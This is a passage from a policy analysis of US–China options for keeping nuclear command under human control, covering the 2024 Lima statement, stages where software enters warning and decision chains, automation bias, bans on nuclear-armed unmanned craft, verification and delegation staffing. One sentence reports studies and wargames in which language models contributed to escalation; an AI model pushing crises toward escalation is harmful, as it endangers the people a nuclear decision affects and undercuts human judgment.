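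China has moved between general and specific language. Its December 2021 position paper said "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control and people must be able to suspend them at any time. At Lima, China referred specifically to nuclear weapons. Its November 2025 arms-control white paper returned to "relevant weapons systems", which must remain under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The white paper also says humans must bear ultimate responsibility, and its English version introduces the term "human primacy".

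Saalman sees the return to general wording as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and may change. The wording could also be harmless, since nuclear weapons are an obvious example of a relevant weapon system and the white paper does not withdraw the Lima statement. An American delegation could ask whether the wording includes nuclear weapons. If a Chinese delegate said yes in a formal session, that would confirm the Lima statement without new text.

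In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which calls for human control over such systems. The United States voted against it. China appears to have abstained, though a delegation should check the official voting record before citing this. The American vote is weak evidence that Washington has abandoned human control, because its published policy already includes much of what the resolution calls for, and nuclear-armed states often vote against texts in which other countries tell them how to run their arsenals.

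### Where software enters nuclear command

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, explain that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems. The American term covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. A promise about "NC3" could therefore cover much less in Chinese than in English. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* also distinguishes the process of deciding from the systems that support it, and expects AI to play a larger part in both over the next decade.

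Human control is easier to discuss one stage at a time. The requirements below are one reasonable interpretation, and neither government has published similar ones.

| Stage | What human control would require | How a person could approve without judging |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Analysts can see what the sensor recorded as well as the software's label for it | The software has already discarded the data that would have raised doubts |
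| Warning assessment | Officers compare separate sources and are free to reject an alarm | They confirm the alarm because the screen shows high confidence |
| Option planning | Planners can explain each option and add others | The leader picks from a list that software has already narrowed |
| Decision | An authorised leader knows how uncertain the warning is and has time to refuse | The leader has two minutes and one recommended answer |
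| Transmission | People authenticate the order and can cancel it before launch | Someone presses "send" on a message that software wrote and addressed |
| Execution | The crew carries out a valid order by a deliberate act | The crew acts because a display says the order is valid |

Software is probably most advanced at the first two stages. Saalman lists Chinese radars and early-warning platforms among the systems that use AI to monitor their surroundings. Data from China's warning satellites and radars is thought to go to joint command posts, where AI could sort it faster than people can. Much of her evidence on weapons and equipment comes from technical journals, the media and industry, so it is better evidence of where AI may be in use than of how much anyone relies on it.

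Both militaries also have reasons to want software in planning. Su and colleagues name warning, targeting and decision support as the main areas of interest. Cotton told Congress that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The Pentagon began trials of generative AI for command and decision support in December 2024, though not specifically for nuclear forces. There have been few nuclear crises to train such a system on, and Su and colleagues cite several studies and wargames in which language models contributed to escalation.

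Neither government acknowledges using software to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can authorise their use. In China, that authority rests with the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, and in a nuclear campaign its orders would probably go straight to the launch units. Sending orders directly saves time but leaves fewer people who could question them.

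For transmission, Saalman's American examples include AI that may help diagnose faults in communications equipment, which is far from letting software issue an order. At the last stage, execution, China has built precision guidance into the DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear warhead. Software steers such a missile after launch and nobody can recall it, so human control of execution has to come before launch.

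### Approving without judging

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to follow it even when other evidence shows it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using students in a simulated flight task. Some students had only the instruments. The others also had a computer aid that was right most of the time, and the researchers told them the aid could fail but the instruments could not.

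When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the instruments. When the aid wrongly told students to act, they obeyed about 65 per cent of the time, although the correct reading was in front of them. The students had nothing at stake, and missile-warning officers train for false alarms, but the same researchers found similar errors among professional pilots.

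In the best-known nuclear case, an officer correctly overruled the machine. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because it showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real attack to involve far more. He could overrule the system because he knew something about how wars start that it did not take into account. An officer who sees only a coloured symbol and a percentage would find it much harder to do the same.

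A percentage can also mislead in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one of every 1,000 periods it assesses. If the chance of an attack in any one period is one in a million, then after an alarm

P(attack) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999)

which is about 0.1 per cent. The alarm is almost certainly false even though the system is "99 per cent" reliable. A second alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality would raise the probability to about 50 per cent. A second screen that shows the same software's output would leave it at 0.1 per cent. An officer who doesn't know whether two alarms come from separate sources cannot judge them, however carefully he reads the screen.

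In a severe crisis the starting probability is higher. If it were one in 1,000, a single alarm would raise it to about 50 per cent. Human judgment is most valuable in such a crisis, when people have the least time to use it. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) were more worried about AI outputs that are meant for rapid decisions and that nobody can validate than about outputs that people can check without time pressure. They knew of no process or measure for assessing proposals to put more AI into nuclear command.

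### The narrow and the broad reading

On a narrow reading, the Lima agreement requires only that a human make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. An RSIS commentary reads it this way and treats the integration of AI into NC3 as a separate matter. CNAS also summarises the agreement as one about the final decision, and the wording supports this reading. China has never publicly accepted more than this for nuclear weapons, and Saalman considers China's definition of human control unclear.

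The broad reading covers everything that informs or carries out the decision. It is the policy of the United States, Britain and France, and the Seoul text is broader still. The Lima sentence, however, is hard to read that way. An American negotiator who wants China to accept the broad reading should present it as a new proposal, because a claim that Xi agreed to it in 2024 would invite a dispute and the text does not support it.

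The case for the broad reading is that a leader can control the decision and still have no real choice if software has selected the evidence and the options. But some Chinese experts have given reasons to be wary of restricting AI in warning systems. A 2018 Tsinghua University report argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when the two sides distrust each other, and a scholar at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable. If they are right, keeping AI out of warning systems could cause the misjudgment that human control is meant to prevent. Su and colleagues, however, expect heavier reliance on AI to increase the risk of both false alarms and missed attacks.

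The two positions are closer than they sound, because the American promise requires a human in the loop but does not ban AI. Cotton made the promise in the same testimony in which he asked for more AI. The promise also covers only "critical" actions, and the government that makes it decides which actions are critical.

The two readings differ on how a warning from an unmanned aircraft may reach the president. Suppose an aircraft with an infrared camera patrols over the Pacific, its software labels a bright spot as a missile launch, and the label goes to a warning centre. On the narrow reading, the software may send that label all the way to the president's screen, provided the president decides what to do. On the broad reading, a person must assess the label first if it is critical to what the president hears. That person would need the image behind the label, the time it was taken and any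 sign that someone had jammed the aircraft or fed it false data. Without the time, an old image could be mistaken for a new one if the aircraft had lost its link and then reconnected.

The two governments' standards for unmanned craft do not line up:

| | American policy | Chinese policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed sensor that feeds missile warning | Human in the loop, if the data is critical to informing the president | Not clearly covered, because a sensor may not be a "weapon system" |
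| Unmanned craft with conventional weapons | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Human control, if it is a "relevant" weapon system |

The United States thus sets stricter requirements for sensors, while China, at least on paper, sets stricter ones for armed craft. Underwater sensors are harder to classify. A UUV's report that foreign craft are gathering outside a submarine base is not a warning of missile attack, but it could lead a government to send its SSBNs to sea or raise their alert. Neither government has said whether such a report would count as informing a nuclear decision. The American wording could be read either way, and under the narrow reading of Lima nobody would have to check the report.

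## Drafting a human-control agreement that covers unmanned systems

A US–China text on human control could contain up to five commitments. The easiest would restate the Lima sentence, and the hardest would limit how data from unmanned sensors may affect nuclear alert levels. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but they have not formally renounced one. Neither the US nor China has proposed the wording suggested below.

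### Restating and defining human control

CNAS urged President Trump in May 2026 to reaffirm the 2024 commitment, arguing that this would fit his own calls for nuclear arms-control talks. The two presidents could say:

> A human being must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, at the time of use, whatever automated systems either country employs.

The Chinese text could include the words 是否使用核武器,必须由人决定, which mean that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This wording would remove the second meaning that the Chinese sentence from Lima allows.

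Neither government would give up a capability that it admits to having. Trump would have to adopt a text that Biden negotiated, and Beijing could no longer leave open whether its phrase "relevant weapons systems" includes nuclear ones. The words "at the time of use" would be the hardest to agree on. Without them, a leader could order missiles to launch automatically if headquarters stops communicating, and still claim that a human had decided. A government that fears a surprise attack on its capital may want to keep that option. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to ensure it could retaliate after its leaders were killed. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at Biden's National Security Council, mentions it in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI* to show that the problem is much older than today's AI.

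A shared definition of "meaningful human control" would be more ambitious. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants one because the two countries could otherwise use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy, The Straits Times reported. He and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution published their proposals in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

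Experts in that dialogue have already found that they need to explain their terms to each other. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains the American team's definitions, and the Chinese team wrote its own. The two glossaries help each side understand what the other means, but they are not a single text that both could sign.

The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) suggested starting with a close look at how each side interprets "human in the loop". It also called a formal pact on the subject "highly implausible", four months before Lima. That forecast has not strictly failed, since the Lima statement is not a formal pact. Su and Chernavski (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommend going beyond the phrase to establish how much human control is required. A definition along those lines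 might read:

> "Human control" means that an authorised person decides on each use of nuclear weapons, can see the evidence, including which parts software produced, and can refuse. An order cannot take effect by default if that person fails to answer.

The last sentence would forbid a system that launches when a timer runs out, and an engineer could apply it as written. The rule on evidence would be new for Beijing, which has never accepted one for nuclear weapons. Washington would have to ensure that a president with only a few minutes to decide can tell a radar reading from a software estimate. Either government could use the word "authorised" to evade the definition, for instance by authorising every submarine captain in advance. The text could name the offices that hold the authority, but an enemy could then target them.

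### No nuclear weapons on unmanned craft

CNAS proposed in 2024 that neither country use unmanned ships, aircraft or undersea vessels to "carry, deploy, or employ" nuclear weapons. Depp and Scharre (2024) also called for agreements on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned vehicles, and in April 2026 The Diplomat published an article headed "The US and China Need to Talk About Unmanned Nukes". The clause itself can be short:

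> Neither Side will operate nuclear-armed unmanned craft at any time.

The definition is harder, because a ballistic missile, a cruise missile and a torpedo all have nobody aboard once they are on their way. A ban that covered them would abolish most of both arsenals. What distinguishes the craft at issue is that the weapon can leave human custody before anyone has decided to use it. A crew launches a missile after its leaders have made that decision. A nuclear-armed UUV could leave port weeks earlier, and during that time nobody would be beside the weapon to guard it, notice a fault or question a false order. The definition should therefore cover craft that can bring the weapon back or wait for a long time:

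> A "nuclear-armed unmanned craft" is a vessel, aircraft or underwater vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon, has nobody aboard who can take control of it, and can either return with the weapon or operate for more than six hours after its release.

The definition does not ban anything by itself, so if a ban proves too ambitious, the two governments could use the definition in a weaker rule, such as a duty to notify each other before testing a craft it covers.

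| Weapon or craft | Can it return with the weapon? | How long can it operate? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | No | About 30 minutes | No |
| Nuclear cruise missile, range 2,500 km | No | About 3 hours | No |
| Ordinary torpedo with a nuclear warhead | No | Less than an hour | No |
| Russia's Poseidon | Not publicly known | Days at least | Yes |
| North Korea's Haeil | Not publicly known | More than 59 hours, by its own account | Yes |
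| Bomber with a nuclear weapon and no crew | Yes | Many hours | Yes |
| The same bomber with a crew | Yes | Many hours | No |
| Large UUV with a nuclear weapon | Yes | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Large UUV with mines or sensors | Not applicable | Days or weeks | No |

The six-hour limit leaves a margin on both sides. A cruise missile that flies 2,500 kilometres at 800 kilometres an hour takes just over three hours, so a two-hour limit would outlaw existing weapons. A 24-hour limit would not cover Russia's nuclear-powered Burevestnik, which the Russian military says flew for about 15 hours in October 2025. Russia calls the Burevestnik a cruise missile, but the definition depends on what a craft can do, not what it is called.

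Russia and North Korea would not be parties to a US–China text, so their weapons are useful here only for testing the wording. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that President Putin announced in 2018. Some reports give its speed as 70 knots, which is hard to believe, but even at that speed it would need more than three days to cover 10,000 kilometres. Moscow could argue that a human decides to fire it, as with any torpedo, and the Lima sentence would probably allow that. However, the war could end while the weapon was still on its way. The Haeil is a smaller underwater drone. North Korea may exaggerate its endurance, but the craft would fall below the limit only if the claimed figure were nearly ten times the true one.

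Whether an optionally crewed bomber fits the definition depends on who is aboard. The US Air Force has said that its new nuclear bomber, the B-21, is designed to allow flight without a crew. In 2012, the commander of Russia's long-range aviation spoke of a possible "pilotless" nuclear bomber, according to CNAS's *The nuclear mission must stay manned* (2016). Because nobody outside can see into the cockpit, a supporting rule could require at least two crew members aboard any bomber that carries a nuclear weapon.

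Large UUVs are the hardest case, because the same hull may carry sensors one month and mines the next. A definition that covered every craft able to carry a nuclear weapon would probably include the American Orca and all of China's large models, and both navies would refuse it. A compromise would cover only craft that a navy has equipped for nuclear weapons, with the mountings, wiring and locks they need. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in February 2026, counted heavy bombers on this basis.

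The ban would have drawbacks for each side. An expert told CNAS that it might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular ship, submarine or aircraft carries nuclear weapons. That conflict looks manageable, because a promise about all unmanned craft would not reveal whether any crewed one was carrying them. Washington would also lose the option of flying the B-21 on nuclear missions without a crew. China would give up an underwater weapon as a possible response to the Golden Dome, the expansion of American missile defences that Trump announced in January 2025. Such a weapon would pass beneath the defences. Putin also presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences.

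The main loophole is that a navy could comply by keeping its UUVs and warheads apart, then join them within hours in a crisis. The wording about equipment would make this harder, because the navy would also have to fit the mountings and locks.

### Attacks by software and alerts from unmanned sensors

Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to begin AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems autonomously. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. A clause based on them, and extended to unmanned craft, might say:

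> Neither Side will let software begin or widen an attack on the systems the other uses to detect a nuclear attack or control its nuclear forces. A person must approve each target. These rules apply to digital attacks, jamming and damage by unmanned craft. They do not imply that attacks ordered by a person are acceptable.

The clause describes the systems in plain words because "NC3" covers less in Chinese than in English, and "command and control" alone might leave out the radars and satellites.

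Both militaries would lose some speed, mainly in cyber defence. Jiang describes how one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity and the other might retaliate, believing it was under attack. Negotiators could let software block traffic on its own side's networks but require a person to approve any action on the other side's. At sea, the same rule would stop a UUV from cutting a cable it had found and classified by itself.

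An officer can satisfy the clause without understanding what he has approved. If a seabed cable carries both conventional and nuclear messages, he may approve cutting it to isolate attack submarines without realizing that he is also cutting nuclear communications. He could also approve a hundred targets in one list, which would leave the timing of each strike to the software. Requiring him to approve each target separately would be safer but slow in a war, when commanders would be most tempted to ignore the requirement.

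A rule on alert levels has no obvious sponsor. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* comes closest, with its suggestion that the two countries might agree on human involvement in early warning. For unmanned sensors, the rule could be:

> Neither Side will automatically raise the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to data from unmanned sensors. An authorised officer will first examine the data, their source and their age.

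The term "unmanned sensors" needs a careful definition because every early-warning satellite is unmanned. A clause that includes satellites covers most of the information either government would use to decide whether to launch. Limiting it to vessels, aircraft and underwater vehicles makes it cover much less but easier to accept, so the negotiators could begin there and leave satellites for later.

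Requiring an officer to check a warning leaves leaders less time to respond. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and the warning reaches a command centre after four. A two-minute check leaves leaders with 24 minutes instead of 26. If a submarine fires the missile from nearby and it arrives in 12 minutes, the same check cuts the remaining time from eight minutes to six. The lost time may matter more to China, since it is still building up its ability to launch on warning. But the United States would also have to rule out automatic precautions it might want in future, such as ordering bombers to take off.

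The clause allows AI in early warning, because software may still sort the data and recommend a response. It is also easy to evade, since an officer could approve every recommendation within two seconds, or a military could describe an automatic step as routine maintenance. The other side might see bombers moving in satellite images but could not tell whether a person or software had ordered the movement.

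### Statements, memoranda and treaties

The legal form of an agreement determines who has to approve it and how easily a later leader can drop it.

| Form | What it needs in Washington | What it needs in Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel statements | The White House approves its own text | The leadership approves its own text |
| Joint statement | The president accepts a common text | Xi accepts the same text |
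| Memorandum between the defence ministries | The head of the Pentagon signs, without a vote in Congress | The defence minister signs with the approval of the Central Military Commission |
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting give their consent | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies it |

Officials have to clear the wording before anyone signs. In China, the foreign ministry's arms-control department handles both AI and nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times. In the United States, the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for AI. An American delegation may therefore need more time to clear a text, although China's foreign ministry cannot commit the military without the Central Military Commission.

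Parallel statements are the quickest form, since each government can use its own words. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev used them to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty. But the two statements can differ, as the American and Chinese accounts of Lima did. A joint statement avoids that problem because it has only one text in each language. Depp and Scharre cite the 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France as a precedent. China signed a joint text on nuclear risks in Shenzhen, so it does not object to joint statements in principle.

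A memorandum is better for details such as definitions and exceptions. The two militaries could amend it without a summit, as they did with the Rules of Behavior in 2015. A memorandum would normally be non-binding. American law generally requires a treaty or an act of Congress for a binding, militarily significant limit on US forces, so the Pentagon could not agree to a binding ban on nuclear-armed craft by itself.

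A treaty would be the most durable form of agreement but the least likely to succeed. Perry World House doubts that anyone can adapt Cold War arms control to three nuclear powers of comparable standing, and warns that polarised politics in democracies and strongman rule elsewhere could prevent governments from negotiating treaties or carrying them out. However, it thinks people overstate the objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will be developing for years.

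The best combination would be a joint statement by the presidents that restates the Lima commitment to human control of nuclear weapons and rules out nuclear-armed unmanned craft, followed by a memorandum with the definitions. The two rules on software attacks and alerts should start as parallel statements, so that each government could describe its own practice without first agreeing on how the other's command system works.

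### What each side can show the other

Inspectors can count missile launchers because launchers are large, take years to build and change little between visits. But a government could show inspectors one version of a program and install another an hour after they left. The inspectors could compare digital fingerprints, which are short values calculated from the program, but they would have to trust the host's machine to report the right one. Inspectors could not tell from even the genuine code how a modern AI system would behave in every situation. Neither military would hand over its nuclear software, since a rival could search it for weaknesses. Even a perfect inspection of the code would not show whether an officer thinks before approving a launch.

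*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers self-imposed limits as an alternative to agreements that nobody can verify. China may prefer such limits partly because some Chinese experts, according to CNAS, think Washington misused arms-control verification to gain an opening into Soviet society. China also prefers multilateral verification to bilateral arrangements.

The ban on nuclear-armed craft is an exception because it concerns hardware. CNAS does not expect states to be able to readily verify whether an unmanned craft carries nuclear weapons. That is surely right at sea, but verification is possible at a dock with the owner's consent. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists detected the warhead of a cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser Slava by holding a radiation detector close to the launch tube.

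Suppose a navy declares 20 large UUVs and has secretly equipped two for nuclear weapons. Inspectors who examine five at random have a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two, and examining ten raises the chance to 76 per cent. They would learn nothing about undeclared craft.

For the other commitments, each government can only provide evidence about its procedures. Officers could brief each other on doctrine. Both sides would fill in the same blank diagram of the steps from a sensor report to a launch order, marking where a person has to act. A 1999 US law bars military exchanges with China that would create a security risk through inappropriate exposure to nuclear operations, so the Pentagon's lawyers would have to approve the content. Briefings are easy to falsify, but each side could question the other's officers and look for contradictions between briefings given a year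 apart.

In a fail-safe review, a government examines its own safeguards against the unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon. Congress ordered one for American forces in the defence act for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, is working with the Grandview Institution in Beijing and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network to build support for such reviews in China. In April 2026 NTI invited Jiang to address 25 experts and officials on the obstacles to nuclear and AI talks. The participants stressed that presidents would have to direct their governments to act.

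The two governments could carry out separate reviews and exchange only the questions they asked, keeping the findings secret. For unmanned systems, the questions might include what happens if a sensor sends old data after a lost link, and whether a forged message could raise an alert. A government that reviews itself may overlook or hide its own faults, but it still has a selfish reason to look for them.

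NTI's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* recommends openly published research on fail-safe protocols for AI in high-consequence uses, where national security permits. Perry World House points out that because AI comes largely from private companies, some of the standards and tests for it are already public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. The US and Chinese militaries could each promise to test their warning software against a published standard without showing the other side the software or the results.

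Visiting officers would learn more from an exercise than from a briefing. The host could feed false data from an imaginary UUV into a training system while the visitors watch the alarm reach a person and see how he responds. The visitors could bring some of the false data, so that the host could not rehearse every answer. The exercise would prove only that the host's officers can work this way, since the real system may have different settings.

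In October 2026 Mint, relaying a CNN report, said that American and Chinese officials were informally discussing a different kind of access: visits to each other's nuclear facilities. The Chinese side first raised the idea earlier in the year, and most of the conversations have taken place on the sidelines of P5 meetings. They have covered the US Department of Energy's national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts, and Washington has indicated that it is open to discussing access to test sites. The two sides have not reached an agreement, and Trump and Xi reportedly did not discuss the visits directly in September.

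Such a visit could help verify the ban on nuclear-armed craft, if specialists from both countries worked out how to check a UUV for a warhead without learning the warhead's design. It would not verify human control, because laboratories design and maintain weapons but do not decide when to use them. China's early interest matters because Beijing has usually resisted this kind of transparency. The two countries' weapons laboratories had an exchange programme in the 1990s, but it ended amid American accusations of Chinese espionage, and new visits could end the same way.

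### Whether such promises are worth having

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a vast biological weapons programme. They can also cite the announcement by Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin in June 1998 that their countries would not aim strategic nuclear missiles at each other. Either country could have reversed this within minutes without the other knowing.

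These cases are a good reason not to rely on a promise the other side would gain by breaking. The Soviet Union thought it would gain from secret biological weapons. A government would gain much less from secretly letting software decide on nuclear war, since a mistake would destroy it too. The commitments on human decision and on alerts therefore depend less on trust than the commitment on attacks, which a commander might break during a war to save a few minutes.

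A promise can also change behaviour inside the government that makes it. Once human control is in standing orders and purchasing requirements, an officer or engineer can object to a system that breaks the rule. This effect is probably stronger in the United States, where Congress and the press can ask questions, which is why some American critics say that any agreement would bind Washington more than Beijing. CNAS acknowledges this concern and cites China's poor record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal as a reason for vigilance. It replies that the United States already has a policy on military AI and can promote responsible behaviour without constraining its own capabilities. That reply is convincing for the Lima wording but weaker for the ban on nuclear-armed craft, which would rule out an option for the B-21.

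Washington should not offer a concession that China can verify, such as keeping American UUVs away from Hainan, in exchange for an unverifiable promise. Neither military should relax its safeguards because the other has made a promise.

Russia and North Korea plan to build nuclear-armed unmanned craft. The objection that nobody does may still hold for the United States and China, since there is no confirmed public evidence of such a programme in either country. But CNAS (2023) warned that this restraint depends on time and circumstance. The American military sees no need for autonomous nuclear weapons partly because it does not see other nuclear powers building them. A single Chinese prototype would remove that reason, and a programme would be much harder to stop once it had a budget and a shipyard.

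The Seabed Treaty of 1971 is a precedent for banning weapons early. It prohibits placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, and the United States, the Soviet Union and later China all joined it. Its American negotiators did not think it covered a submarine that merely rests on the bottom, which leaves a gap that a UUV could also use. The two navies would give up little by closing that gap now. But doing so would take up negotiating time, and presidents who want an easy success might announce the ban without agreeing on the harder rules for attacks and alerts.

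## Who should take part

The rules on attacks and alerts are hard to write partly because the people who could judge them seldom work together. Few officers who run unmanned boats know how a missile warning reaches a president, and missile-warning specialists have probably never had to avoid a drifting boat at night. Each agenda item therefore needs its own expert, and these experts must know before the meeting what they are not allowed to say.

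### Matching people to questions

The last column below is a suggested list of what either government would normally keep secret. Each delegation should write its own list and have its government approve it, because an expert who is unsure what they may discuss will probably say nothing.

| Expert | Question that needs this person | What this person may not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Ship and drone operators | How soon can a supervisor notice a problem and turn the craft? | Patrol routes, detection ranges, control frequencies |
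| Submarine officers | What would a crew do after an unexplained impact? | Patrol areas, noise levels, whether a boat was nearby |
| Autonomy engineers and testers | What does the craft do when it loses its link or its position, and how often did that happen in tests? | Source code, conditions that reliably defeat the software |
| NC3 specialists | At which step must a person act before a warning goes further? | Sites, codes, backup arrangements, exact timings |
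| Maritime lawyers | Would this clause concede anything on immunity or coastal rights? | Legal advice on planned operations |
| Arms-control diplomats | Which words could both capitals approve? | Fallback positions |
| Coast guards | Who reaches a drifting craft first, and with what orders? | Patrol schedules, detailed rules on force |
| Intelligence officers | Could the other side break this rule unnoticed? | Sources, and what they have already seen |
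| Technical interpreters | Do both texts require the same act? | Their own side's private discussions |

Intelligence officers should do their work at home, before and after the meetings. They can tell a negotiator which clauses are worth having, but if they attend, the other side's engineers will be more guarded. Interpreters need the authority to stop a discussion. The Lima sentence can be read in two ways in Chinese, and somebody who knew both languages and the subject might have caught that during the talks.

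Submarine and NC3 specialists will be the hardest to recruit. In *Taking Stock*, a collection of American and Chinese assessments of earlier nuclear dialogues, former Pentagon official Roberts (2020) recalls that the Americans asked how China would command nuclear weapons at sea and learned little of substance. The United States is short of specialists too. Roberts found that China had brought many young people into the field over 15 years, while the number of American experts had not grown.

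Experts also need to consider what their questions reveal. When the Americans said they were worried that China based nuclear and conventional missiles together, the Chinese replied that this made them more confident in the practice. An American submariner who describes exactly which Chinese UUV would alarm him could likewise make the Chinese more confident in it.

### Offices that do not match

U.S. Indo-Pacific Command covers the whole region under one commander, but China divides its coast among several theatre commands. Since China reorganised its military in 2016, these commands have run most operations, while the navy mainly trains and equips forces. Yet naval headquarters has led the Chinese delegation at MMCA talks. An admiral from headquarters can agree on a signal for unmanned vessels, but the Southern Theatre Command gives most of the orders to the ships off Hainan, so it needs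 to take part too.

In August 2026 Admiral Paparo met General Yang Zhibin in Canada. UA.News describes the meeting as their commands' first face-to-face talks in two years. Yang heads the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, so anything he agreed to would not bind the officers responsible for Hainan.

The mismatch is greater for nuclear forces, because China has no equivalent of U.S. Strategic Command. The Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles, the navy operates the submarines, and the Central Military Commission (CMC) controls their use. A Rocket Force officer could not say what a submarine crew would do, and a submariner could not discuss launch authority. Only someone from the CMC's Joint Staff Department could plausibly speak about both subjects.

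The United States has tried to arrange talks between the two nuclear forces before, in 2006, when President Bush proposed a dialogue between the commanders of Strategic Command and the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was then called. According to Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to Roberts's collection, the proposal led to one experts' seminar at the Pentagon in April 2008. An American arms sale to Taiwan that year prevented the follow-up.

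The Pentagon's usual partner is the CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation. At the defence policy talks of December 2025, Alvaro Smith, a deputy assistant secretary, met Major General Ye Jiang, the office's deputy director, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Senior Colonel Wang Wei, who led the Chinese side at the crisis-communication talks in November 2026, is a deputy bureau director in the same office. Smith's office helps write American policy, whereas the Chinese office manages foreign contacts and commands no forces, so its officers usually have to refer technical questions to others. An American delegation should send its questions weeks ahead and ask for the people who can answer them to attend.

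The State Department and the Foreign Ministry are better matched, since both have arms-control specialists, but the ministry cannot speak for the military. Mallory Stewart and Sun Xiaobo led their November 2023 consultation. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the Americans hoped for more openness about China's nuclear forces, and that a senior US official complained of learning nothing new.

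Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng are the counterparts on AI, so the Pentagon and the CMC would both have to join before the AI Dialogue could discuss weapons. In May 2026 a Pentagon chief accompanied a US president to Beijing for the first time since the countries normalised relations, according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). Defence chiefs who travel with their presidents could at least settle which offices should attend.

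### Purges and changes of personnel

In December 2023 General Charles Brown, then the most senior American officer, spoke by video with General Liu Zhenli, head of China's Joint Staff Department. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025. In January 2026 Beijing announced investigations of Liu and of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer below Xi. Within about two years of the call, new officers would have had to rebuild any working relationship between Brown's post and Liu's.

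The purges have reached almost every Chinese office that these talks would need. The Communist Party expelled two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, in June 2024. In October 2025 it expelled nine senior officers, including the commander of the Rocket Force and Yang's predecessor at the Eastern Theatre Command. Xi had brought the Rocket Force commander in from the navy only two years earlier to replace another purged officer.

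The MMCA and the crisis-communication group both met in November 2026 despite these changes, but the changes probably affect what people say in the meetings. A newly promoted officer has little reason to risk an unscripted answer to a foreigner, and the officers who remember earlier understandings may be gone. Chinese officers were already guarded before the purges, so this effect is an inference. United Daily News reported that China did not disclose who represented it at the November MMCA session, but no reason was given, and the omission may be routine.

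The Americans can reduce the damage from turnover by inviting whoever holds a given office instead of a named individual. Each side should also appoint a deputy who attends every meeting, and the two delegations should approve a short written record so that a new general can see what his predecessor accepted. An officer's absence is poor evidence of a change in policy, since he may be under investigation.

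### What the unofficial dialogues achieved

American and Chinese scientists began an unofficial dialogue on arms control in 1988. Yao writes in Roberts's collection that it was still running in 2020, but she considers two later Track 1.5 series the most successful. In these, officials attended in a private capacity alongside academics. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, spent about $5 million on the two series' 22 meetings from 2004 to 2019, or roughly $227,000 each. Half were in Beijing and half in Hawaii. At their peak the Beijing meetings drew more than 80 people, including weapons scientists, diplomats and officers of China's missile force, who at first came only to observe. The American side included retired four-star commanders.

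In 2008 the American delegates learned that China was reviewing its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Yao says they later stopped questioning whether the promise was sincere, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. The two sides also compiled a catalogue of confidence-building measures and tried tabletop exercises. Nearly the same people met twice a year, and Yao thinks this built personal trust.

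Very little of this affected policy. The Chinese experts seem to have agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept an American invitation to official talks, but the Party leadership refused. Roberts is almost as critical of Washington, which did not adapt its policy to what its delegates had learned. The meetings did, however, help new officials master the subject quickly.

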